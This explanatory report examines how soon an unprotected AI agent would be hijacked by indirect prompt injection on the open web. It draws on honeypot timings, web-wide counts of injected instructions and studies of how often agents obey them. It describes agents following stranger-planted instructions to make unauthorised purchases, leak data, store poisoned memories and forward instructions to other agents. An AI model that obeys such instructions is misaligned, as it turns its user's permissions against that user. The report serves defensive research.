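# How quickly would an unprotected AI agent be compromised on the open web?

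## What does it mean for an AI agent to be compromised by a web page?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account, a folder of files or a command line. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, acknowledges that the term has no settled definition and offers a working description based on the use of external tools. A plain chatbot writes text for a person to read, while an agent also writes commands that ordinary software carries out. The software opens the page, saves the file or sends the message, then returns the result to the model as more text. The model reads the result and writes the next command, repeating the process until the task ends.

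Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. Anyone can post a product review or send an email, and some people put instructions in them so that an AI agent reading the text will follow those instead of its user's. These are called injected instructions, and the attack is called indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text that a model receives as input.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can leave text where the victim's system is likely to retrieve it, without needing any access to that system. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and on test applications they built. They argued that applications that integrate language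 models "blur the line between data and instructions".

### Why the line blurs

Most software keeps instructions apart from data. When a visitor types a name into a web form, a well-built site sends the database its command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix. David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page are all in the same sequence. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who doesn't have them.

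Developers label the parts of the sequence with markers that show where the user's words and a tool's output begin. The model is supposed to use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these labels affect a model's internal activity in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from that activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect.

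They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. Where the model had been reasoning to itself, the classifier correctly gave "own reasoning" an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with all the labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words, so the result depended almost entirely on how the text sounded. Text that sounded like a user but arrived as tool output, as web pages do when an agent reads them, produced much the same confusion. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot repeat it on the leading closed models, which may keep the roles apart better.

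### From a page to an action

Suppose somebody asks an agent to find a recipe for lentil soup and put the ingredients in a basket at an online grocer. The model writes a command to search, then another to open a recipe page. The surrounding software fetches the page and adds its text to the sequence, including readers' comments. One commenter asks AI assistants to add a certain brand of mustard to the order, though the recipe doesn't call for mustard.

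The model now has to continue a sequence that contains two requests about the basket, one from its user and one from a stranger. It may ignore the comment, mention it to the user, or write a command to add the mustard, which the software then carries out. In that last case, the agent has used its permission to fill the basket on the stranger's behalf, and the stranger didn't have to break into anything.

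For the jar to end up there, the agent had to read the comment and the model had to follow it. The encounter rate is how often an agent reads content that carries an injected instruction. The conversion probability is the chance that an agent that reads such content is compromised by it. A test that combines the two can mislead, because an agent that never opened the page looks as safe as one that read the comment and ignored it. Lia and Dipta (2026) avoid this problem in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* by recording whether each text they planted reached the agent.

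### Four outcomes

Researchers often report a single "attack success rate". At least four different things can hide under it.

The mildest form is a distorted answer, where the agent tells its user that the soup needs this mustard and does nothing else. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant built on GPT-5 that advised simulated users choosing among three products. A seller controlled only the text attached to its own product, yet the share of users who settled on that product rose by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three environments tested. The harm can be subtle, because the assistant could make its case from true facts and the user still made the final choice. Simulated users may be easier to sway than people, so the size of the effect is more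 uncertain than its direction.

An unauthorised action can be as minor as adding a jar to a shopping basket or as serious as sending a file to a stranger. Most tests of agents measure such actions, but they define a successful attack differently. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a study of training against injection, used several tests. One counted an attack as successful when the model's output responded to the injected instruction, and another when the agent called the attacker's chosen tool. A third gave separate scores for agents diverted at any point and agents that finished the attacker's task. The definition greatly affects the results. In *WASP*, the test with two scores, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that agents started the injected task in 16 to 86% of cases and completed it in 0 to 17%. They attributed the gap to agents not being capable enough to finish, so the low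 completion rates offer little reassurance now that agents are far more capable.

An average success rate can also hide how much harm each attack would do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported an average success rate of 57% across five injected tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* therefore recommends looking at each task separately. An agent can also carry out the attacker's task and then complete its user's request, so a completed request doesn't prove that nothing went wrong. For this reason, *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, separately measures whether the attacker's aim succeeded and whether the user's task was completed.

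An injected instruction is persistent if it stays in an agent's memory or settings after the session ends. Many agents keep notes between sessions, so a web page could get a shopping agent to record that the household always buys a particular mustard. A single bad page can then affect every later session until someone cleans the memory. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a test application. Injected text made the application talk like a pirate and save part of the text to its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and then it talked like a pirate again.

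Finally, an agent can pass the instruction on. For example, it might email the recipe to a friend and copy the stranger's request into the message, which the friend's agent then reads. Greshake and colleagues built a small version of this too, with an email assistant that read a message, looked through the address book and forwarded the injected text. Each transmission from a compromised agent to a clean one is a hop. An instruction spreads only if agents pass it on, but it doesn't have to cause visible damage. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a filter could block the harmful command while the agent kept storing and forwarding the instruction, making it an "asymptomatic carrier". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the security foundation OWASP has separate entries in its list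 of agent risks for poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and cascading failures.

An agent is compromised, or hijacked, when it has carried out an action or stored an instruction on behalf of someone other than its user or operator. Forwarding an injected instruction counts as an action. A distorted answer alone does not count as a compromise, because it is hard to tell from outside whether an agent that repeats a glowing review obeyed a hidden instruction or just believed the review. This definition therefore leaves out some real harm to people who rely on the agent's answers.

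### What "unprotected" leaves in place

An unprotected agent runs on default settings, with no added filter on what it reads, no isolation from the rest of the system and no human approving its actions. It still has whatever resistance its developer trained into the model. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists safety training separately from the automated monitors, sandboxes (closed environments in which a program can do little damage) and confirmation requests that surround its products. Some commercial products come with these outer layers switched on, so "unprotected" best describes an agent that somebody assembles from a model and a few tools and leaves running.

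Training can make an agent much harder to compromise. Most of the attacks OpenAI knows of try to get ChatGPT to send private information to a third party, and most of these fail because the trained model refuses, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). OpenAI is describing its own product, but others also find large differences between models. In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026), the same test hijacked GPT-4o in 62 of 90 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A model that was never hijacked in 90 runs can still be vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that people found at least one working attack against each of 13 leading models in a public competition with more than 250,000 attempts. How long an unprotected agent would last therefore depends on the model, and any estimate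 applies only to a particular one.

### How soon, and how far?

The first question is how long after its first exposure to the open web an agent is first compromised (its time to compromise). The second is whether an injected instruction could copy itself from agent to agent like a worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help.

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, measures spread. Here it is the average number of agents that one compromised agent goes on to compromise, and R0 is its value while all the others are still clean. If R is 2, ten compromised agents lead to twenty more, and those to forty. If R is one half, ten lead to five, then to two or three, and the outbreak dies out. The threshold between growth and decline, R = 1, is called the epidemic threshold. R depends on the conversion probability, the contact rate (how many other agents a compromised agent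 reaches in a given period) and the recovery rate (the share of compromised agents that somebody cleans in that period).

Researchers can directly measure how soon ordinary computers are attacked by putting a honeypot online. A honeypot is a decoy system with no real use, so any contact with it is evidence of who attacks, how and how soon. Honeypots for AI exist too, but they measure other things. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, imitate AI services, which internet-wide scanners index within hours of their going online. Their decoy replies with prepared text and runs no model, so it records what attackers try but cannot show whether an agent would have been compromised. *Hunting for AI Hackers* describes a honeypot designed to detect AI agents among its attackers, which confirmed one in three months.

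No published study up to late 2026 appears to have timed the compromise of agents browsing freely, though a few come close. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a personal website whose pages carried a harmless hidden request to automated visitors. The first apparent response came three days after the text went up. That measures how long it took for a page to get a response, not how long an agent could browse before a page compromised it. The visitor was OpenAI's bulk page collector, and it didn't fill in the field for its own name, as a simple program that follows every link might do.

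*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an agent with a published address that received 4,000 emails from 1,600 people in three days, all trying to extract a secret. The agent never leaked it. But it ran on a strong model with fifteen lines of security instructions, and its attackers had been invited.

Researchers have measured the components of time to compromise separately. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injected instructions and, in separate trials, tested how often models obeyed them. Combining an encounter rate (how often an agent meets injected instructions) with a conversion probability (how often it obeys them) gives an estimate in pages read, which the agent's reading speed converts to hours. The estimate is only as good as the match between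 these measurements. The probability that an injection distorts a summary is weak evidence of how often one would cause an unauthorised purchase, and the frequency of injected instructions across the whole web may be very different from their frequency on the pages an agent visits.

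## How quickly are unprotected computers attacked on the internet?

Someone usually breaks into an unprotected computer on the open internet within hours, and sometimes within minutes. The clearest measurement comes from *Observing Attacks Against Hundreds of Exposed Services in Public Clouds*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In July and August 2021, Unit 42 put 320 honeypots (decoy computers) online in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, split equally among four common services: SSH, which gives remote access to a command line; RDP, which shows a remote desktop; Samba, which shares files; and Postgres, a database. The researchers gave the honeypots a few accounts with passwords such as "guest" and "password", and counted a honeypot as compromised when a stranger logged in to one of these accounts. Software then wiped the honeypot and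 restarted it.

Attackers compromised 80% of the honeypots (decoy systems) within 24 hours and all of them within a week. On average, SSH honeypots lasted about three hours, Postgres eight and a half, RDP eleven and Samba 41. But one attacker got into 96% of the Postgres honeypots within 30 seconds.

The first break-in also took longer than the later ones. Strangers logged in to each SSH decoy an average of 26 times a day, or about once every 55 minutes, but the first login took three hours. Part of the difference is presumably the time attackers take to find a new machine. Geography may explain another part, since SSH decoys in the Asia-Pacific region drew more than three times as many attacks as those in Europe, and a few rarely attacked machines can raise the average wait.

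### Discovery, attempt and compromise

Reports that a machine came under attack "within minutes" often describe discovery or an attempted break-in rather than a compromise. Discovery happens when a stranger's software connects to the machine and records what is running there. An attempt is a try at getting in, for example by guessing a password, and a compromise is an attempt that succeeds. A honeypot can time only the events that its design allows.

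Boddy's *Exposed* reports how soon strangers tried to log in to SSH honeypots that the security firm Sophos ran in ten Amazon data centres in January and February 2019. Anyone could try a username and password, but the honeypots rejected every login. The first attempt came after 52 seconds in São Paulo and after an hour and 45 minutes in Ireland, and five of the ten honeypots had received one within 19 minutes. Once established, each honeypot received about 13 attempts a minute. Together with Unit 42's figure of three hours, this suggests that an SSH server gets its first password guess within minutes and, if its passwords are weak, its first intruder within hours. The comparison is rough because the two studies were more than two years apart and used different honeypots.

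In a six-month experiment described in TechTarget's *Attackers discovering exposed cloud assets within minutes*, another security firm, Orca, planted Amazon access keys in nine kinds of online service and timed how long attackers took to find and use them. Attackers found the decoys on GitHub, where programmers publish code, within two minutes and used the keys almost immediately. They found decoy storage folders within an hour but took eight hours to use the keys inside. They took four months to use the same kind of key in a registry for packaged software.

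*Container Orchestration Honeypot* (Spahn, Hanke and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 25 decoys, each a complete virtual machine. Most ran real software for managing containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run). The researchers put them online on 21 March 2022, and the first attackers arrived within minutes. Over 94 days the researchers recorded 191 attacks, mostly attempts to use the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Of these, 138 hit two machines that ran the container program Docker on an unencrypted port. Two other machines ran Docker on an encrypted port and had four attacks in total. Fifteen of the 25 machines had none. The counts are too low because the researchers blocked repeats of attacks they had already seen, but that can't explain why some machines had no attacks.

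*Long-Term Study of Honeypots in a Public Cloud* (Agrawal, Rist and colleagues at Microsoft, 2022) also found uneven traffic. Over eleven months, attackers repeatedly hit five decoys that only minimally imitated a service, but showed little interest in a sixth that allowed more interaction. The study had only one decoy of that kind, so it is hard to tell whether attackers recognised the trap or had no use for what it offered.

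### Why the wait is so short

Attackers can scan every address in IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, so they don't need to choose a victim. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion possible addresses. A scanner that tries a million a second gets through them all in 72 minutes, and many scanners run at once. Unit 42 cites a monitoring project that was detecting more than 700,000 scanning addresses a day. Scanners will therefore reach a new machine soon, even if nobody knows it exists or cares who owns it.

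Once attacks begin, how soon a machine is compromised depends on how weak it is. If strangers make *v* attempts an hour and each has a probability *p* of working, the average wait for a break-in is about 1/(*v* × *p*) hours. Boddy's decoys received about 757 attempts an hour. At that rate, a server would last about 80 minutes on average if one guess in a thousand worked, and 55 days if one in a million did. Real attackers reuse the same lists of common passwords, so a password that is on no list could last far longer than the formula implies. Still, the formula fits Unit 42's finding that, across its four services, the time to first compromise was roughly inversely proportional to the number of attackers.

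Defenders have little control over *v*. Unit 42 blocked known scanners from 48 of its decoys, using lists of 600 to 3,000 addresses, and saw no significant drop in attacks. Attackers change addresses too quickly for these lists to keep up, because 85% of the attacking addresses appeared on only one day.

A newly published flaw can raise *p* within hours. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes decoys running marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code. On 8 April 2026, marimo's developers disclosed a flaw that gave any visitor a command line without a password. Over the next 12 hours, visitors from 125 addresses scanned the decoys and went no further. One other visitor broke in 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure, and later stole the planted credentials in less than three minutes. The 9 hours and 41 minutes are counted from the disclosure, so they measure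 how quickly attackers can exploit a newly published flaw, not how long a machine survives after going online.

The same firm's decoys recorded similar times for other AI software. Sysdig saw the first attempt against LMDeploy, which serves language models, 12 hours and 31 minutes after the disclosure of a flaw. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* reports that attackers first tried to exploit Langflow, a tool for building agents, within 20 hours and first succeeded in stealing data shortly before the 25-hour mark.

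A company's storage folders are harder to scan for than new code on GitHub, which appears in public where anyone can watch for it. Nobody can list all of a company's folders from outside, so attackers have to guess folder names or find a link. Orca left such links on public sites and found that attackers arrived sooner when there were more links.

### Decoys that imitate AI services

AI software now attracts the same scanners. Several groups have built decoys of Ollama, a program that runs language models on a user's own computer and has no password by default. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* counted 91,403 sessions on such decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days, sending harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has, to find out which models would answer. GreyNoise thinks a professional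 attacker was drawing up a list of targets, which counts as discovery on the scale used here.

A longer study, *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), found the same balance. Its four Ollama decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days from 29 June 2026. About 79% were only requests for the software's version or its list of models. A small number were attempted attacks, including efforts to read private files, install cryptocurrency miners and make the supposed model use tools. None could succeed, because the decoys had no model behind them.

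Hammouchi and Lenzini ran their wider range of AI decoys for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes came within hours, and 71% of the 2,342 source addresses sent a single request. Three sources sent 601 requests carrying a program written to steal cloud credentials. The researchers also planted keys for imitation commercial AI services. A stranger would have had to find a key before using it, and nobody used one.

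The decoys most similar to an AI agent imitate the software around it. Clawdbot, later renamed OpenClaw, is an agent that people run on their own machines to handle their messages and files. Its gateway, the program that connects the agent to its users and tools, originally required no password by default. For *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) put an imitation gateway online in January 2026. The first probes arrived within minutes, and within hours attackers were sending commands written for that software. Some tried to inject instructions into the model. The more skilled attackers ignored the model and attacked the gateway directly, which in a real installation could have given them stored passwords and private conversations.

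Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys of several agent frameworks, in which strangers got agents with command-line access to run commands for them. The successful sessions ended with the server mining cryptocurrency. Wiz inferred the prompts from the commands that ran, so how the attackers got the agents to run them is less certain than the outcome. Wiz also doesn't report the time to first compromise. Attackers often want the computing power more than the agent. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* reports that strangers tried to use its decoy models to run their own hacking agents, in one case against a live website.

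Amazon recently caught what it judged to be such a hacking agent. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had set up a decoy server offering tools for AI models, including one that appeared to hand out cloud credentials. The intruder chose that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions, tested the credentials within ten seconds, and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. Once an attacker like this gets in, the owner has almost no time to react.

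The times below come from different designs and start from different moments, so they are not a ranking.

| Decoy | Clock starts | First contact or attempt | First compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH server, 2019 (Boddy) | Machine goes online | Login attempt after 52 seconds to 1 hour 45 minutes | Impossible by design |
| SSH server, 2021 (Unit 42) | Machine goes online | No figure | 3 hours on average |
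| Samba server, 2021 (Unit 42) | Machine goes online | No figure | 41 hours on average |
| Key on GitHub, 2023 (TechTarget) | Key goes online | Discovery within 2 minutes | Almost immediate |
| Key in a storage folder, 2023 (TechTarget) | Key goes online | Discovery within 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Agent gateway, 2026 (Fogel and Cohen) | Decoy goes online | Probes within minutes, tailored attacks within hours | No figure |
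| Langflow, 2026 (SC Media) | Flaw becomes public | Attempt within 20 hours | Just under 25 hours |

### Agents that attackers can reach, and agents that go to them

An agent with an open port is exposed in the same way as any other computer with an open port. Conscia cites a count by the scanning company Censys showing that the number of OpenClaw installations visible to anyone scanning the internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 between 25 and 31 January 2026. A stranger who takes over the gateway doesn't have to manipulate the model, so the model's training offers no protection. Based on the honeypots, hours to a few days seems a fair guess for how long an installation with no password would survive, but nobody has timed break-ins on a large set of real installations.

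Attackers can also contact a public inbox whenever they like, but they need to know its address, much as they need the name of a storage folder. Publishing the address can remove that obstacle at once, as it did for Irarrázaval's email agent. Attackers could then make as many attempts as they liked, but every message had to get past the model, and *p* stayed very low. The time to first contact is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an agent with an inbox will be compromised.

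Unlike a computer that accepts incoming connections, an agent that only browses makes only outgoing ones, so a scanner that tries every address on the internet finds nothing to attack. The stranger who wants to sell mustard can't contact the shopping agent, so they can only leave a comment under the lentil soup recipe and wait for an agent to read it.

An idle SSH server can be broken into within a day, but a browsing agent is exposed to injected web pages only when it reads them, so its exposure is better measured in pages read than in time online. If it reads ten times as many pages of the same kind, it meets injected instructions about ten times as often. The number of scanners doesn't affect this rate. It depends on the share of pages the agent reads that carry injected instructions, which honeypots that wait for visitors can't measure. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection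 in 84 days, but their decoys never read a web page or document, so this is no evidence that such text is rare.

Honeypots can also be used to study agents that visit an attacker's system. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven decoys that the security firm NebuSec built to trap ARTEX, an AI agent that tests other systems for weaknesses and that criminals also use. When ARTEX examined six of the decoys in laboratory tests, NebuSec's code ran inside the agent's container in 33 of 36 runs. The seventh decoy worked in all eight of its runs. These results show that visiting a hostile system can be nearly as dangerous as having an open port. None of the traps used prompt injection, so the results are little evidence of how well models resist it. The tests also didn't measure how often an agent at work would run into such a trap.

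Some attacks combine the two routes. Conscia describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let a malicious page attack the gateway through the user's browser, even when the gateway accepted connections only from the user's own computer. A scanner could not have found such an installation, and its owner might reasonably have thought it was closed to the internet.

A version of Unit 42's experiment for browsing would send 320 agents on ordinary tasks and record how many pages each one read before a stranger first took control of it. The honeypot times apply to an agent's open ports and, with more caution, to its inbox, but without such an experiment they can't be used to estimate how quickly an agent would be compromised while browsing.

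## How often does a browsing agent meet injected instructions?

The largest count so far implies that about one in 124,000 public web pages carries an injected instruction. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 crawl from Common Crawl, a free web archive. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named sites or servers). They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, and those pages were on only 285 hosts.

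An agent's encounter rate could be hundreds of times higher than this average or many times lower. The count also includes many harmless instructions and omits others that might do harm.

### How the researchers counted

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages for keywords, because running a language model over them all would have cost too much. They collected known attack phrases from research papers and industry reports, then swapped in other verbs and nouns until they had 3,963 phrases. More than half of the 27,860 matches were false alarms, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

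To remove these, two reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and surroundings, opened representative pages in a browser, and kept only text that served as an instruction to a machine. However, they accepted every match in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers don't display. They reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use in a header.

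To get a broader picture of what people write, the researchers added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found these by searching for the phrases directly, so the additions can't improve the estimate of how common injected instructions are. The evidence on where people put the text and what they want from it covers all 15,387 instructions.

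### Where the text sits

About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers. Most of the others were in the page's code, including programmers' comments and the structured data that sites publish for search engines. Even instructions written as text in an ordinary part of the page were rarely visible to people. Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages containing 4,608 of these instructions in January 2026 and could confirm only 236 as visible.

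An agent meets instructions in HTTP headers only if its software passes the headers to the model. In the Common Crawl sample, 45% of the instructions were in headers, so an agent whose model never receives headers would meet little more than half of them. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) tested Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that they received headers during everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was up.

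### What the authors wanted

About 58% of the instructions were meant to disrupt the model's work, nearly always by getting it to produce random numbers or other nonsense. About 27% were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, 20% to expose bots, for example by getting them to put a telltale phrase in a job application, and 10% to promote a product, a page or a job candidate. Only 157 instructions, or 1%, were meant to make the model run commands, and 13 were meant to extract secrets. These shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can have several aims.

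Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Many of these operators were apparently protesting against companies that collect their pages to train models, and had no particular agent or user in mind. Another 18% came from material that other people supply to a site, such as job adverts.

Fewer than 2% came from comments and other user posts, which is how the stranger in the lentil soup example would reach a shopping agent. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions in such posts on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million. The rate must be higher among pages that accept comments, but nobody has counted how many of the 1.2 billion pages do.

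### How long the text stayed up

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of pages already had an injected instruction three months before the October 2025 crawl, 77% had one six months before, and 66% a year before.

These figures make injected instructions look longer-lasting than they are, because a single crawl is more likely to catch text that stays up for a long time. An instruction that stays up for a year can appear in twelve monthly crawls, while one in a comment that a moderator deletes the next day would probably appear in none. When the researchers rechecked the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary parts of the page were no longer there. Some may still have been up, since a site can show an automated browser a different page.

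### What other scans found

Google reported a similar mix of motives in April 2026, after searching monthly Common Crawl archives of two to three billion pages each. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each match looked out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, requests for AI agents to stay away, and guidance on how to summarise a page. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these seemed to be experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published.

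Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year. But Google didn't give the number of cases, so the rise could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. If the numbers are small, a few new sites or a change in which sites the crawler reached could explain the whole rise.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes twelve cases of injected instructions on live sites, some with a clearly criminal purpose. Four tried to get an agent to spend money, one each on running shoes, a subscription, a donation and a $5,000 transfer. A page selling "military" glasses contained 24 separate attempts to get an automated reviewer to approve it as an advert. Unit 42 knows of no case in which such instructions fooled an advert reviewer in actual use.

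Khodayari and colleagues have no category for attempts to make agents send payments. Such attempts may be extremely rare, may have appeared only after October 2025, or may use wording that didn't match the keywords. The researchers may also have put some of them in their catch-all category. Mascellino (2026) later reported, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

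Attempts to destroy data made up 14% of the cases in Unit 42's monitoring data, while 1% of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found tried to run commands of any kind. The 14% is a poor guide to the web as a whole because Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of cases, and a security company's monitoring probably picks up more suspicious sites than a general crawl does.

It is also unclear how organised these injections are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of "organized tooling". Copying would explain it just as well. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they found, and the most common one, on 373 hosts, was only a request for random numbers, the kind of joke that can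 spread by copying without any organisation.

In the newest large scan, Andrews, of the security company Signals Corps, searched only the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, nearly all used it to point those systems to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Thirty sites sent injected instructions, and 22 of those were pranks. Signals Corps also searched 113,457 sites' llms.txt files, which guide AI systems, and found injection attempts in two. Neither scan looked at the pages themselves, so neither updates the figure of eight per million.

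### Why the rate may be too low

Khodayari and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because their keyword search would have missed instructions in other languages, in images, or in disguised or unfamiliar wording. Someone trying to steal money has more reason than a prankster to avoid well-known phrases, so the instructions the search missed may be more dangerous on average than the ones it found.

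Keyword searches do even worse in places where people discuss prompt injection as part of their work. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, tried a list of similar length on GitHub. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 116 of the remaining 123 matches were false alarms. They abandoned keywords and searched instead for text that agents receive but GitHub doesn't display to people.

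Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawling, so it contains little social media. Google left social media for a later study, and nobody appears to have published a count of injected instructions there. None of these scans gives a separate figure for product reviews either.

A site can also show an AI agent a different page from the one a crawler sees. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Sorting visitors this way is the first step in showing an injected instruction only to agents, though it doesn't mean these sites were hiding anything.

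### Why the rate may be too high

A few sites account for much of the total. Five of the ten most common templates came from six hosts at most, but they covered about 3,400 pages, more than a quarter of all the pages in the larger set. An agent working through one of those hosts could meet the same instruction on page after page, so encounters will tend to come in clusters with long gaps between them. An agent that never visits those hosts would meet noticeably fewer injected instructions than average.

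Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injected instructions among the 10,000 most visited domains and a concentration of cases among those ranked between 100,000th and millionth. An agent that sticks to well-known sites probably meets fewer injected instructions than one that follows links to obscure sites. Job listings and shopping sites were exceptions, with higher rates even among some of the more popular domains.

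Most of these instructions wouldn't compromise an agent even if it obeyed them, because they would only spoil its answer. At most 151 pages had instructions to run commands or reveal secrets. Even if all of those had come from Common Crawl, that would be about one page in eight million. About 41 more pages had traps meant to make a bot reveal itself, for instance by contacting an outside address. An agent that did so would be compromised, even though the page's author only wanted to catch bots.

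### Rates where the writer expects an AI reader

Most web pages have no particular AI reader, so their writers gain little by writing for one. The rates of injected instructions are very different where a writer knows that an AI system will read the text and can gain from it.

On GitHub, many projects now use agents to sort issues, which are problem reports that anyone with an account can file. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They found 2,281 hidden texts meant for AI systems, about 16 per million items. Two thirds were notes from projects to their own agents, and much of the rest set rules for agents or told them how to write. Only 43 were attacks, about one per 3.3 million items.

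Hidden texts of all kinds became more common over the summer of 2026, rising from 7 per million new issues and proposed changes in June to 15 per million in September. Nearly all of the growth came from projects' notes to their own agents. Attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and 11 of the 15 in June came from one account on one day. The rise in the total is therefore not evidence of a growing threat.

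The attackers chose their targets, and 19 of the 43 attacks were on projects belonging to six large technology companies. Four were on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. GitHub numbers a project's issues and proposed changes in a single sequence, and Gemini CLI's had reached 28,901 by the fourth attack, in August 2026. An agent that read every item would have met an attack about once in 7,200 items, more than 400 times the rate for GitHub as a whole. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that looks through old issues can still read the attacks.

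Job applicants have an even more direct motive. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence automated screening in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these hidden texts contained no instruction, only extra material such as lists of skills. So at most roughly one resume in a thousand had a hidden instruction, still more than 100 times the rate for web pages. Rates can be even higher where nearly every reader is an agent. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) classified 10% of 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as injections.

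The studies behind the following rates used different methods and definitions, so only the large differences mean much.

| Where the text was | What the researchers counted | Rate per million | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Pages with any injected instruction | 8 | Khodayari and colleagues |
| Public web pages | Pages with an injected instruction in a user's post | 0.1 | Khodayari and colleagues |
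| All of GitHub | Hidden attacks on agents | 0.3 | Nakibly and Babo |
| Gemini CLI's pages on GitHub | Hidden attacks on agents | About 140 | Nakibly and Babo |
| Resumes | Hidden text meant to influence screening | About 10,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Resumes | Hidden instructions | At most about 1,000 | Zhang and colleagues |

The web-wide rate is probably the closest of these for an agent that reads recipes and compares groceries, though shopping sites seem to have more injections than average. The rate may not stay that low. In October 2025 a mustard seller had little to gain from a comment addressed to shopping agents, because few people used them. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, since more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can now use their own agents to cut costs.

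## How often does an agent obey the injected instructions it reads?

Published estimates of how often an agent obeys the injected instructions it reads range from well under 1% to more than 90%, and much of that variation depends on who or what wrote the instructions. Models rarely obey instructions people have already left on web pages. People competing for prizes succeed somewhat more often, at least against weaker models. Software trained to attack a particular set of tasks can succeed most of the time, even against models that do well on other tests.

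### Instructions already on the web

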